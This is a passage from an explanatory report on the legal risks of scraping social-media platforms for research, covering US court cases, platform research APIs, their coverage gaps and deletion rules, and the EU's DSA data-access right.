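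Liability clauses tend to favour the company heavily. X's developer agreement requires users to cover X's costs if their use of the data leads to certain legal claims, and some public universities cannot legally promise this. X's general US terms limit its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid it in the previous six months, while the scraper's liability has no limit.

### Facebook's actions against the Ad Observatory and AlgorithmWatch

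A company can also stop a study without going to court, as Facebook did twice in the summer of 2021. Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory had built Ad Observer, a browser extension that thousands of volunteers installed. It copied the political ads each volunteer saw on Facebook and the site's explanation of why that person was targeted. Facebook's public ad library left out much of this targeting information.

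Facebook demanded in October 2020 that the project stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which also cut off their permitted access to the ad library's API and to CrowdTangle, although the dispute was over a different tool.

The company cited privacy, saying the extension collected usernames and profile links from people who had never agreed to take part. It also pointed to its 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. The researchers replied that the only non-participants whose details they collected were advertisers, who had paid to be seen. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and supported their account. The FTC then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and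 Facebook conceded that the settlement had not forced it to close the accounts.

That exchange badly weakened Facebook's justification. After Cambridge Analytica, the company had good reason to be wary of academics collecting data through volunteers. But Mozilla had reviewed Ad Observer's code and found that it did not collect data about volunteers' friends.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, ended its study of Instagram under pressure from Facebook, which had not sued. About 1,500 volunteers had installed a browser add-on that recorded the posts Instagram showed them, and early results suggested that the feed favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook disputed the method. According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook told it in May 2021 that the project broke Instagram's terms and EU data-protection law, and that the company would move to "more formal engagement" if they could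 not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and shut the project down in July. Facebook denied making any such threat.

Facebook's data-protection complaint concerned the people whose posts appeared in volunteers' feeds. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted these people's data on arrival, and that anyone could confirm this in the published code. No court ruled on either side's argument, because AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of Facebook's size.

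Both projects recorded feeds through volunteers' logged-in accounts, because personalised feeds exist only for logged-in users. The Bright Data ruling would therefore have been little help to them. Researchers can sometimes collect public posts without agreeing to a platform's terms, but measuring what a recommender system shows real people requires using accounts bound by those terms.

### How many researchers the legal risk deters

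When X announced its damages clause, the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, predicted that the clause would stifle research. The institute linked it to X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which the only losses X could point to came from the group's protected speech. The clause sets a fixed charge per million posts, so X can claim a loss that doesn't depend on what a researcher publishes.

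The best figures on deterrence come from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's 2023 survey, which predates the damages clause. Researchers reported that they feared being sued by X even though there was no fixed penalty at the time. No comparable survey shows how many projects the clause has stopped. Many academic studies need far fewer than a million posts a day, and for them the scraping ban matters more than the damages.

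Counting abandoned projects would also miss the studies nobody proposed. A doctoral student who hears about the Ad Observatory may choose another subject before applying for funding, and a university's lawyers may reject a plan without any platform knowing it existed. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a 2020 study of scraping clauses, argues that researchers judging whether a project is ethical should consider the source of the data and the purpose of the work as well as the terms. An ethics board can approve a project on those grounds, but its approval gives the researchers no defence if the platform sues for breach of contract.

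## What US courts have decided about scraping for research

In the United States, a platform can sue a researcher for breach of contract, and it can also argue that scraping is a form of hacking or that getting past a technical block violates copyright law. Most of the rulings come from disputes between companies, so researchers have to judge how far those rulings apply to academic work. Many also come from federal trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

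### Computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, covers anyone who obtains information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access they have. It applies to almost every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and a company can sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year. Platforms used to argue that their terms of service determined who had authorization, so a researcher who broke a scraping ban would also be violating the CFAA.

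The Supreme Court undermined this argument in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his login gave him access to the database. The court overturned his conviction. It held that people exceed authorised access only when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to reach. The justices compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written rule can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

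The best-known ruling on scraping came a year later. hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. LinkedIn demanded in 2017 that it stop, and hiQ sued for the right to continue. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, reasoning that nobody needs authorisation to read a page with no access restrictions. Techdirt's *Appeals Court Says That Scraping Public Data Off A Website* (2022) welcomed the decision and complained that prosecutors and companies had long stretched the CFAA to cover all sorts of conduct. But the appeal concerned a temporary order, so the judges decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about the CFAA, not that it had won the case.

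hiQ then lost on contract. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by paying contractors who used fake accounts. A month later hiQ settled, accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. It also accepted CFAA liability for reaching password-protected pages through fake accounts, although a settlement sets no precedent. Researchers who cite hiQ as proof that scraping is legal are relying on half of the case.

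In *Sandvig v. Barr*, Christian Sandvig and other academics asked a federal court in Washington, DC, in 2016 to rule that the government could not prosecute them under the CFAA for their research on hiring websites. They wanted to create accounts for fictitious job seekers to test whether the sites discriminate by race or sex, but the sites' terms banned false information. In March 2020 Judge John Bates found that breaking a website's terms does not violate the CFAA. He dismissed the case as moot because the planned research was not a crime.

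*Sandvig* is the ruling most relevant to the sockpuppet accounts that researchers use to study recommender systems. It is encouraging, but it doesn't bind other courts or stop a platform from suing for breach of contract.

A warning letter from a platform matters more when the data is behind a login. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures, a site that let people manage several social-media accounts in one place, had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed to share their accounts. In hiQ's case, the same court found that this ruling did not apply because Facebook's pages required a password.

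The Power Ventures ruling makes data donation legally riskier than it looks. Like Power Ventures, New York University's Ad Observatory had its users' consent and continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. Its best defense against a CFAA claim would have been that its browser extension copied pages the volunteers had opened themselves, whereas Power Ventures accessed Facebook on its users' behalf.

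### Contract claims against logged-out scrapers

In *Meta v. Bright Data*, Judge Chen ruled that Meta's terms did not cover scraping done while logged out. Meta dropped the rest of its case in February 2024, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

The ruling helps researchers only with pages that a logged-out visitor can see. Reddit's planned login wall would hide most of its posts from those visitors, so the ruling would no longer help researchers scrape them.

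### Copyright pre-emption

Another Bright Data case offers a defence that could protect researchers who have accepted a platform's terms. Federal copyright law can override, or pre-empt, state-law claims that interfere with it, including contract claims. If a platform uses its terms to stop people from copying posts, a defendant can argue that the platform is trying to create a private version of copyright.

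X sued Bright Data in July 2023 for scraping and selling millions of records from the platform. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which does not entitle it to stop others from copying them. Alsup found that X was using state law to claim that right anyway, including over copying that federal law would allow as fair use. Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) attributes the loss partly to X's misunderstanding of copyright.

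X had also claimed that the scraping burdened its servers. Copyright law does not pre-empt that kind of claim, but Alsup found that X had not described enough actual harm. In November 2024 he let X proceed with an amended complaint about damage to its servers. A researcher who collects posts slowly faces little risk from such a claim.

Relying on pre-emption alone would be unwise. Other courts have reasoned that enforcing a contract doesn't conflict with federal law, because a contract binds only the two parties who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. The appeals court that covers Texas took roughly this view in 1990, in a case that didn't involve scraping. X now sends most disputes with its users to Texas, so a researcher it sued there might fail to persuade the judge to follow Alsup.

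### X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The closest US case to a dispute over academic scraping is X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation. Scraping was one of two ways CCDH had obtained its data. For *Toxic Twitter*, a report published in February 2023, it used SNScrape, a program that collects tweets through Twitter's own search function, to gather 9,615 public tweets from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and Musk had reinstated. The report estimated that these accounts could earn the company up to $19 million a year in advertising.

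For other publications, CCDH used Brandwatch, a commercial service that analyses social-media posts and had a licence from X. One of these publications was an article disputing Musk's claim that hate speech on the platform had fallen. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer. According to X, it used a login borrowed from the European Climate Foundation, which was a customer.

X sued in July 2023. It claimed that CCDH had breached the terms of service by scraping, violated the CFAA by using the borrowed login, and caused Brandwatch to break its contract with X. However, the losses X described came from lost advertising. X said that at least eight companies had paused their advertising after seeing CCDH's work and at least five had put off planned campaigns, and that this had cost it tens of millions of dollars.

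Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed every claim in March 2024. He wrote in the *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech".

The contract claim failed because the losses X claimed were not foreseeable. Under California law, someone who breaks a contract generally owes only for losses that were foreseeable when the parties made it. CCDH had accepted the terms in 2019, three years before Musk bought Twitter and began restoring banned accounts. Breyer found that CCDH could not have known then that collecting tweets would cause X to lose this much advertising.

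He also relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A public figure who wants damages for the effects of a publication must meet the standard for defamation by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. X had not sued for defamation, and its lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had not claimed any loss from the scraping itself, apart from what CCDH published.

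X then asked to add other losses. Its staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating what CCDH had taken, and X said it had spent tens of thousands of dollars or more on measures against scraping. Breyer refused, reasoning that there was little to investigate because the tweets were public and CCDH had named its tool and described its sample in the report. He also thought it implausible that collecting 9,615 tweets would have led X to repair its systems, and contrasted this with commercial scraping large enough to slow a website down. That reasoning protects a small study much better than one that collects millions of posts.

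The CFAA claim failed because X did not allege technological harm, such as corrupted files, which Breyer read *Van Buren* to require. The data CCDH viewed was on Brandwatch's servers, and X did not allege that anyone had altered or deleted it. X's spending on lawyers and an internal inquiry did not count as technological harm. The claims about Brandwatch's contract failed partly because CCDH had not persuaded Brandwatch to do anything, since any failure by Brandwatch to secure the data happened before CCDH gained access.

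Breyer did not decide whether using SNScrape counted as scraping under X's terms, whether the scraping ban was void on public policy grounds, or whether CCDH's use of a borrowed login was unauthorised. His order therefore gives researchers no right to scrape, but it helps them by making it hard for a platform to win damages for criticism based on scraped data.

A researcher who joins X today would also have a weaker foreseeability argument than CCDH did. They know how Musk runs the platform, and X's terms now set damages in advance for anyone who collects more than a million posts in a day. The First Amendment argument doesn't depend on when someone signed up, so it would still protect them against claims for lost advertising.

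X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that Breyer had turned ordinary claims for economic losses into a defamation claim X had never made (MLex, *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case*, 2024). The argument has some merit, since a company can have a legitimate interest in enforcing its contract whatever the other side publishes. But X would still have to identify a loss caused by the scraping itself, and Breyer found none that was both plausible and foreseeable.

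Civil-liberties groups asked the appeals court to go further than Breyer had. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) from the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute argues that the scraping ban harms the public interest and is therefore unenforceable against this kind of research. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *ACLU, Knight Institute and Digital Rights Groups Support Nonprofit in Lawsuit* adds that research based on scraping has given regulators evidence they needed to act against platforms.

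The judges seemed unconvinced by X at the appeal hearing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Researchers would benefit most from a decision based on the First Amendment. If the judges rule against X only because its losses weren't foreseeable, a platform could in response change its terms of service to list the losses it expects from scraping.

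### X's lawsuits against Media Matters

X's lawsuits against Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, concern a published report rather than data collection. In November 2023, Media Matters reported that ads for major brands had appeared on X next to neo-Nazi content, and X sued in Texas within days. X accused Media Matters of using an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and of refreshing the feed until ads appeared next to extremist posts. X argued that the report misled readers about what ordinary users see.

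X also sued abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters’ Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) reports that X pursued defamation claims in several places for 15 months before Media Matters tried to bring them together in San Francisco. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Media Matters had waited too long and that X's Irish case could continue (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

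A legal right to scrape would not protect against this kind of lawsuit. Researchers who use sockpuppet accounts are exposed to it because they often give an account extreme interests to see how the recommender system responds. They can reduce the risk by reporting exactly how they configured the account and how often they loaded the feed, and by not presenting the result as a typical user's experience.

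### Anti-circumvention claims

Platforms have recently begun to sue scrapers under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 copyright law. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Platforms argue that the section also covers bot detection, including CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Because the claim doesn't depend on terms of service, a platform can bring it against a scraper who never opened an account.

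Reddit has used both the older state-law claims and the newer DMCA claims. In June 2025 it sued the AI company Anthropic in a California state court for breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, among other things. In October it filed a DMCA case in New York against several companies, including SerpApi, which sells data from Google's search results, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said that Perplexity's citations of Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop scraping. The defendants allegedly took Reddit posts from Google's results pages, which they could do without visiting Reddit or accepting its terms.

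Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is human. Google had itself sued SerpApi for getting past the tests. SerpApi replied that even if it had solved puzzles and imitated a person's browser, this was "not the equivalent of breaking a lock", according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*.

On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi, as reported in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. The DMCA covers only measures that protect copyrighted works, and some results pages contain none. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* reports that the judge permanently dismissed the claims about those pages but gave Google 21 days to revise its claims about copyrighted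 material such as licensed images. To succeed, Google would have to allege that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect them.

Reddit did better later that month, when Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let its main DMCA claims proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). The defendants had argued that SearchGuard does not control access to pages that anyone can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) explains that the judge disagreed, comparing the system to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found that short extracts from posts can be original enough for copyright.

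The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to. Reddit described its agreements with its users and with Google in enough detail to suggest that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, while Google said little more than that it held licences. Other platforms whose users own their posts could plead their cases as Reddit did. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Reddit has not yet proved its claims.

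Ignoring a robots.txt file, which can't block anyone, is safer. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, also in New York, ruled that doing so is not circumvention (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

If other courts follow Engelmayer, a university researcher could violate the DMCA while collecting posts that anyone can read. Reddit alleges that SerpApi evaded SearchGuard by using proxies, which disguise where a request comes from, and by giving false browser details. Academics who scrape sometimes use the same techniques to avoid blocks. Paying a company to do the scraping might not protect them, because Engelmayer held that Perplexity could have violated the law directly by setting the search parameters and running the queries itself. A research group that uses a service like SerpApi to study how Google ranks election news does much the same.

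An academic purpose may not be a defence to a circumvention claim. Copying posts for analysis can be fair use, but fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and circumvention is a separate violation. US appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show a link between circumvention and infringement. The Ninth Circuit does not require one. Judge Engelmayer did not have to decide the question because he found a link in Reddit's case.

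The DMCA also lets a plaintiff claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving any loss. If a scraper got past 10,000 CAPTCHAs and a court counted each one separately, the minimum would be $2 million. A court must waive damages for a non-profit educational institution that proves it had no reason to know it was breaking the law. A team that had set its software to evade detection would find that difficult to prove.

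Some of Reddit's complaints apply poorly to academics. Reddit says it lost licence fees because Perplexity could get the posts through SerpApi, and that scraping defeats its users' ability to delete sensitive posts. Non-commercial researchers don't take sales from Reddit, and they can delete their copies of posts when users delete the originals. These differences might persuade a company not to sue, or a judge to award less, but they don't make circumvention lawful.

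### Legal risks and the cost of defence

The risks below are for research in the United States and assume that the researcher does not publish private information.

| Act | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting public posts slowly, without an account and without evading blocks | Low | *hiQ* on the CFAA and *Meta v. Bright Data* on contract favour the researcher |
| Ignoring robots.txt while logged out | Low | A 2025 ruling found that this is not circumvention, but terms of service may still forbid it |
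| Scraping a few thousand public posts while logged in | Contested | This usually breaches the terms, but X could not show recoverable losses from CCDH's scraping, and its appeal is pending |
| Creating test accounts with false details | Contested | *Sandvig* found no crime, but the platform can still sue for breach of contract |
| Solving CAPTCHAs or disguising a scraper as a person | Contested, with potentially large damages | Reddit's DMCA claims are proceeding, while a judge dismissed Google's |
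| Using someone else's login | High | Breyer dismissed X's claim for lack of technological harm and did not rule that the access was lawful |
| Continuing to collect data behind a login after a demand to stop | High | Power Ventures lost under the CFAA even though its users had consented |
| Scraping more than a million X posts in a day after accepting its terms | High | X can claim damages fixed in the contract, although a court may find them unenforceable |

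Even researchers with a strong case may not be able to afford to defend it. CCDH won within eight months but was still defending that victory on appeal more than two years later. Breyer remarked that the sum X wanted was presumably enough to shut down a small non-profit. He suspected that X wanted to amend its complaint partly to prolong the case and raise CCDH's costs. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, has also had to fight the US government over possible deportation and lost a court case about it in September 2026, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *We will not be silenced* (2026).

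CCDH benefited from being sued in California, where an anti-SLAPP law lets judges dismiss weak claims against speech early and makes the losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees. The law doesn't cover federal claims, such as those under the CFAA or the DMCA. Texas has a similar law, but the federal appeals court covering Texas decided in 2019 that federal courts cannot apply it. A researcher whom X sues in a Texas federal court could therefore win and still have to pay their own lawyers. Researchers who sign up with a personal account may be sued personally, so they have reason to find out in advance whether their university would pay for their defence.

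## What official research tools leave out

Researchers who don't want to risk a lawsuit over scraping can apply to use a platform's own research tools. The Meta Content Library covers public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and TikTok's Research API covers public videos. Both include comments and view counts but leave out part of what ordinary users see.

### Applications and closed computing environments

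Meta grants access to researchers from universities and non-profit research institutions. Since December 2025, the French data-access centre CASD has reviewed their proposals (Meta, 2025). Its review typically takes two to three weeks, and Meta can take another two to three weeks to process the application. Access lasts two years.

Approved researchers can search the Library through a website or an API. The website shows only the top 1,000 results for a search, most viewed first by default, so it is a poor way to estimate how common something is. The API returns more, but researchers must run their code in a closed remote environment and can take out only their findings. Meta's *Overview* of the API forbids downloading the posts themselves "by any means".

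Meta's *Secure computing platforms* compares the two environments researchers can use. Meta's own is free, and its automated export allows code and graphs but not tables or summary statistics. The other belongs to SOMAR, a social-media archive at the University of Michigan, whose staff review each export and can approve tables. In March 2026 SOMAR introduced a $1,000 set-up fee and a $371 monthly fee, so a new team pays $5,452 for its first year. Researchers working in SOMAR's environment have no internet access and can't take screenshots, according to ICPSR's *SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)*.

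Closed environments make leaks less likely but results harder to check. In *Threads*, the Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ considers the API below a minimal standard for transparency because researchers can't move structured data to their own computers.

The rules on bringing data in are a bigger problem for research on influence. Suppose a team has surveyed 1,000 Instagram users about an election and recorded which posts each of them saw. In July 2026, Meta's *Frequently asked questions* still ruled out uploading any dataset to Meta's environment alongside the API's data. The team therefore couldn't link its survey answers to the API's posts there, and it couldn't export the posts to link them elsewhere. Meta's December 2025 terms (Meta, 2025) also forbid combining its data with other data without permission, and let Meta end a researcher's access for any reason or none. However, Meta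 doesn't ask to review papers based solely on Library data before publication.

TikTok accepts academics from the United States, the UK, Canada, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, along with some researchers in Brazil. According to its *Research Tools*, TikTok asks applicants to disclose their funding and show that their project has undergone ethical review, and it typically replies within four weeks. Non-profit groups outside universities must use a closed system, the Virtual Compute Environment. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that TikTok can monitor everything these groups do there and that its staff check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. The groups can retrieve 5,000 records a day while testing their code, compared with 100,000 a day through the API.

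### Comparing real feeds with the research tools

Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, measured how much of a feed these tools return. They used two sockpuppet accounts that posed as adult men in Switzerland. The Instagram account recorded the Explore feed from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and the TikTok account recorded the For You feed in January and February 2025, around the German federal election. Each account liked posts that an AI model identified as being about the election, which influenced what the platform recommended next.

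The accounts recorded over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours of browsing. Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer searched the research tools for every post, including the non-political ones. They could look up TikTok videos by ID. The Content Library doesn't accept an Instagram post's ID or web address, so they matched creators first and then searched for each caption. They checked 79 posts without captions by hand.

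| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded posts available to researchers | About 75% | About 50% |
| Data fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |

Bekavac and Mayer attribute the losses to three filters. Scope rules exclude whole posts, metadata rules remove information about the posts that remain, and operational rules limit how much researchers can retrieve and what they can do with it. Bekavac and Mayer did not divide the losses among these filters because the platforms don't explain why a post is missing, but the study's other figures give a rough indication.

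On TikTok, 77% of the recorded posts were still online on 4 March 2025, shortly before or during the search that found about 75% of them. Nearly all the posts missing from the search had therefore probably disappeared from TikTok itself. Researchers still lose these posts, but expanding the API's coverage of current posts would not recover them.

On Instagram, the likely cause is a rule about followers.

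### Follower thresholds and other exclusions

The Content Library includes a public personal account only if it has a verified badge or enough followers. Instagram's threshold was 50,000 followers in January 2024, and Meta has since lowered it three times. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of their recorded posts came from accounts below each later threshold.

| Minimum followers | In force from | Recorded posts from smaller accounts |
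|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | April 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2.47% |

These percentages probably overstate how much researchers could not view. They cover all accounts, but Meta's viewing threshold applies only to personal accounts. The Library has included business and creator accounts of any size.

Downloads from the Library's website have had stricter rules. In March 2026, Meta still allowed downloads of posts from Instagram accounts of any type only if the account had a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers. By July, Meta's *Data dictionary* gave the download threshold as 100 in one place and 25,000 in another. The finding that half of Instagram posts were unavailable matches the 25,000-follower rule almost exactly, although Meta had lowered the viewing threshold to 1,000 before Bekavac and Mayer searched the Library. Their 50% therefore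 seems to describe what researchers could download in early 2025. Researchers could probably view considerably more at the time, and they can view even more today.

Even the lowest threshold excludes newly created accounts, although a recommender system can show their posts to a large audience. New accounts that qualify may take up to four days to appear in the Library. A coordinated network whose accounts typically last under two days, like the one Ichikawa and colleagues found on X, might therefore never appear there.

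TikTok's API has no follower threshold but excludes creators under 18, who made 0.64% of the recorded posts. That share could be much higher in a study of teenagers' feeds. The API can take 48 hours to add a new video. Neither tool covers live streams or Stories that expire after a day. Bekavac and Mayer also count Stories saved as profile highlights as missing, but Meta added these in November 2024, according to its changelog. The Library may also omit age-restricted posts, and it has no posts from China, North Korea, South Korea or Togo.

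Removals affect some subjects more than others. On 4 March, 54% of the political posts that the TikTok account had recorded were still online, compared with 79% of the others. At each of three checks, 32% to 42% of the missing posts had more than 100,000 plays.

The gap between political and other posts is large, but it comes from one account, and fewer than one in ten of its posts were political. "Political" may also have a narrow meaning here, because the AI model that classified the German videos was instructed mainly to check whether they supported Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. The removal rate may therefore not apply to videos about other parties. It also doesn't show that TikTok took the videos down, since campaigners may have deleted their own after the vote on 23 February.

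### Missing AI labels and distribution data

When Instagram displays a post, it sends the user's browser much more information than appears on the screen. Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 data fields for one post. Meta's Content Library supplied 100 of them through its API and 14 through its website. In July 2023, another team found 186 fields on TikTok's website and 32 in its Research API. TikTok may have added fields since then. A field count is also a crude measure, because many fields may be of no use to a researcher.

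Some of the missing Instagram fields could be useful. `gen_ai_detection_method` appears to record how Meta identified a post as AI-generated, and `has_high_risk_gen_ai_inform_treatment` appears to mark AI content that needs a stronger warning. The names `is_quiet_post` and `sharing_friction_info` suggest that these fields record whether Instagram showed a post to fewer people or made it harder to share.

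Without the AI fields, researchers can't use Meta's classification to find AI-generated posts, or compare how people react to posts with and without a label. Without the distribution fields, they can't tell whether a false claim got few views because users ignored it or because Instagram limited its reach, so they can't judge whether Meta's measures against misinformation work.

Bekavac and Mayer inferred what the fields mean from their names, because Meta doesn't document them. A field might be obsolete or not match any label that users see. Meta's list of fields from July 2026 still contains nothing for AI labels or reduced distribution on Facebook and Instagram posts. Withholding these signals from approved researchers offers little protection against spammers trying to evade detection, because Meta already sends the fields to ordinary users' browsers.

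The view counts researchers get also have limits. Meta counts repeat views by the same person and gives no figure for posts with fewer than 100 views. TikTok's counts can be ten days out of date, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so researchers can't use them to follow a video's first hours.

### Query limits

Meta lets each researcher retrieve 500,000 records in any seven-day period. TikTok allows 1,000 requests a day, each returning up to 100 videos or comments, and says it can't grant exceptions. These limits are high enough for many keyword searches. A team could collect 100,000 TikTok videos about an election in a day.

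The limits are much tighter for a team that starts with a list of posts people saw. Bekavac and Mayer's accounts each received 200 to 300 posts in about an hour of browsing, roughly what a regular user might see in a day. Because the Content Library can't look up Instagram posts by address, each post may need its own search. Bekavac and Mayer report a limit of 1,000 queries a week, which would cover one day's feed for about four people.

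Checking whether the tools are complete can also break the rules for using them. TikTok's research terms ban scraping, and both TikTok and Meta restrict linking their data with data from elsewhere. Meta's terms also forbid using its tools "for benchmarking purposes", which could cover an audit. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their method conflicts with such rules, but argue that a researcher who had only the platform's tool could never discover what it leaves out. That is a strong argument for an exception, but a company could still close the researcher's account.

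### Public videos missing from TikTok's API

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit AI Forensics, found that TikTok's API fails to return many videos that are still public. They started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users donated. The API initially returned nothing for 70,239 of them, and its error messages didn't explain why. The researchers scraped TikTok to see which of these videos were still public, then tried the API again.

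| Result for the 70,239 missing videos | Share |
|---|---|
| No longer public | 36% |
| Retrieved after further attempts | 18% |
| Public but still unavailable through the API | 46% |

The last group is about one in eight of all the donated videos. TikTok excluded videos from Canada, which explains part of the group. Almost 10,000 were advertisements, and 32 were TikTok's own announcements, including its chief executive's response to a proposed US ban. The researchers could not explain 21% of the 70,239, or nearly 6% of all the donated videos. Some may have come from creators under 18, but a random check suggested that this was not the only reason.

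The researchers also found a fault in how the API handled large requests. If a batch of 100 video IDs included some that were no longer public, the API could omit public videos too. Regrouping the missing videos into new batches of 100 recovered about 12,000. Looking up videos one at a time recovered only a few hundred more and used one request per video. At that rate, the daily limit would cover only four or five people's feeds. They stopped to write their report after confirming that about 19,000 videos were still unavailable, so they had not individually rechecked every video in the final group.

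For a second test, which didn't depend on donated data, the researchers spent a week in May 2025 recording the first 100 videos that TikTok showed each day to a logged-out visitor in Germany. They then requested ten random videos from each of 339 creators, leaving out recent uploads that the API might not have added yet. The API returned all ten for 69.3% of the creators and none for five (1.5%), including *The Sun*, a British newspaper with 30 million followers.

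In both TikTok audits, about a quarter of the videos were missing at first, but the causes differ. Most of the videos missing from Bekavac and Mayer's audit had probably left the platform, while more than half of those that Entrena-Serrano and colleagues never retrieved were still public. A researcher who searches by hashtag wouldn't notice either problem, because the API just returns a shorter list. The donated-video audit dates from spring 2025, so TikTok may have fixed some of the faults since. At the time, the company agreed to discuss the findings but gave no public explanation.

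### Deletion duties and users' privacy

Researchers may also have to delete data they have already collected. TikTok requires them to refresh their datasets at least every 30 days and remove anything the API no longer returns. CSMaP's *The Problem with TikTok's New Researcher API Is Not TikTok* noted that the original terms required this every 15 days. SOMAR's users must delete withdrawn posts every 180 days and certify that they have. Meta's own environment deletes all query results on the first of each month, including posts that are still public. Researchers keep their code and graphs and can repeat their searches, but Meta's *Data deletion* warns that the new results won't match the old ones.

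Repeating the searches also uses up the quota. At 500,000 records a week, one researcher can collect a little over 2 million records between monthly deletions, and so could never hold a much larger dataset all at once.

Bekavac and Mayer's figures suggest that political videos disappear more often than others, so the remaining posts are less representative than they would be if deletion were random. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 videos from a feed like theirs, of which 97 are political. At the removal rates they measured, 52 political videos and 715 others would remain by early March, and the political share would fall from 9.7% to 6.8%.

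Deletion can also create false trends. Older videos have had more time to disappear, so a researcher might conclude that the share of political content was increasing when it had not changed. Tech Policy Press' *TikTok's API Guidelines Are a Minefield for Researchers* raised this problem with TikTok's original rule. Deletion hinders studies of moderation most, because they need the posts that broke the rules. Stanford FSI's *TikTok just announced the data it's willing to share. What's missing?* adds that a removed video can look the same in search results whether TikTok or its creator took it down.

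Users who delete a post about an illness, or a video they made as a teenager, reasonably expect it to be gone, and a researcher's copy defeats that expectation. Meta gives this as its reason for the monthly deletion. The argument is weaker for a party's campaign advertisement or for posts by a network of fake accounts.

Researchers could protect most users and preserve some evidence by deleting each post's text, images and username but keeping its date, topic and approximate view count. Platforms could help by publishing how many posts they removed and how many posts users deleted themselves. Neither step would preserve the wording or images that a study of AI-generated propaganda might need, so some projects would still have to keep full copies under tight security.

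Meta's deletion rules exempt approved projects that help to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU. A team studying only a US election gets no exemption, even if it uses the same secure environment.

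## The EU right to publicly accessible data

Meta's exemption for research on systemic risks uses nearly the same words as Article 40(12) of the DSA, which gives researchers a legal right to public platform data. The right covers designated platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has placed under the DSA's strictest rules. Researchers apply directly to the platform, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They don't need a regulator's approval first, as they do for non-public data under Article 40(4). This saves a step, but it lets a company decide who may study it, and the Commission can correct the company's decisions only afterwards.

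### Conditions for access

To qualify, a researcher must:

- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and protect personal data, and describe how they will do it;
- show that the access and its duration are necessary and proportionate, and that the results will contribute to the study of systemic risks;
- use the data solely for research that helps to detect, identify or understand systemic risks in the EU.

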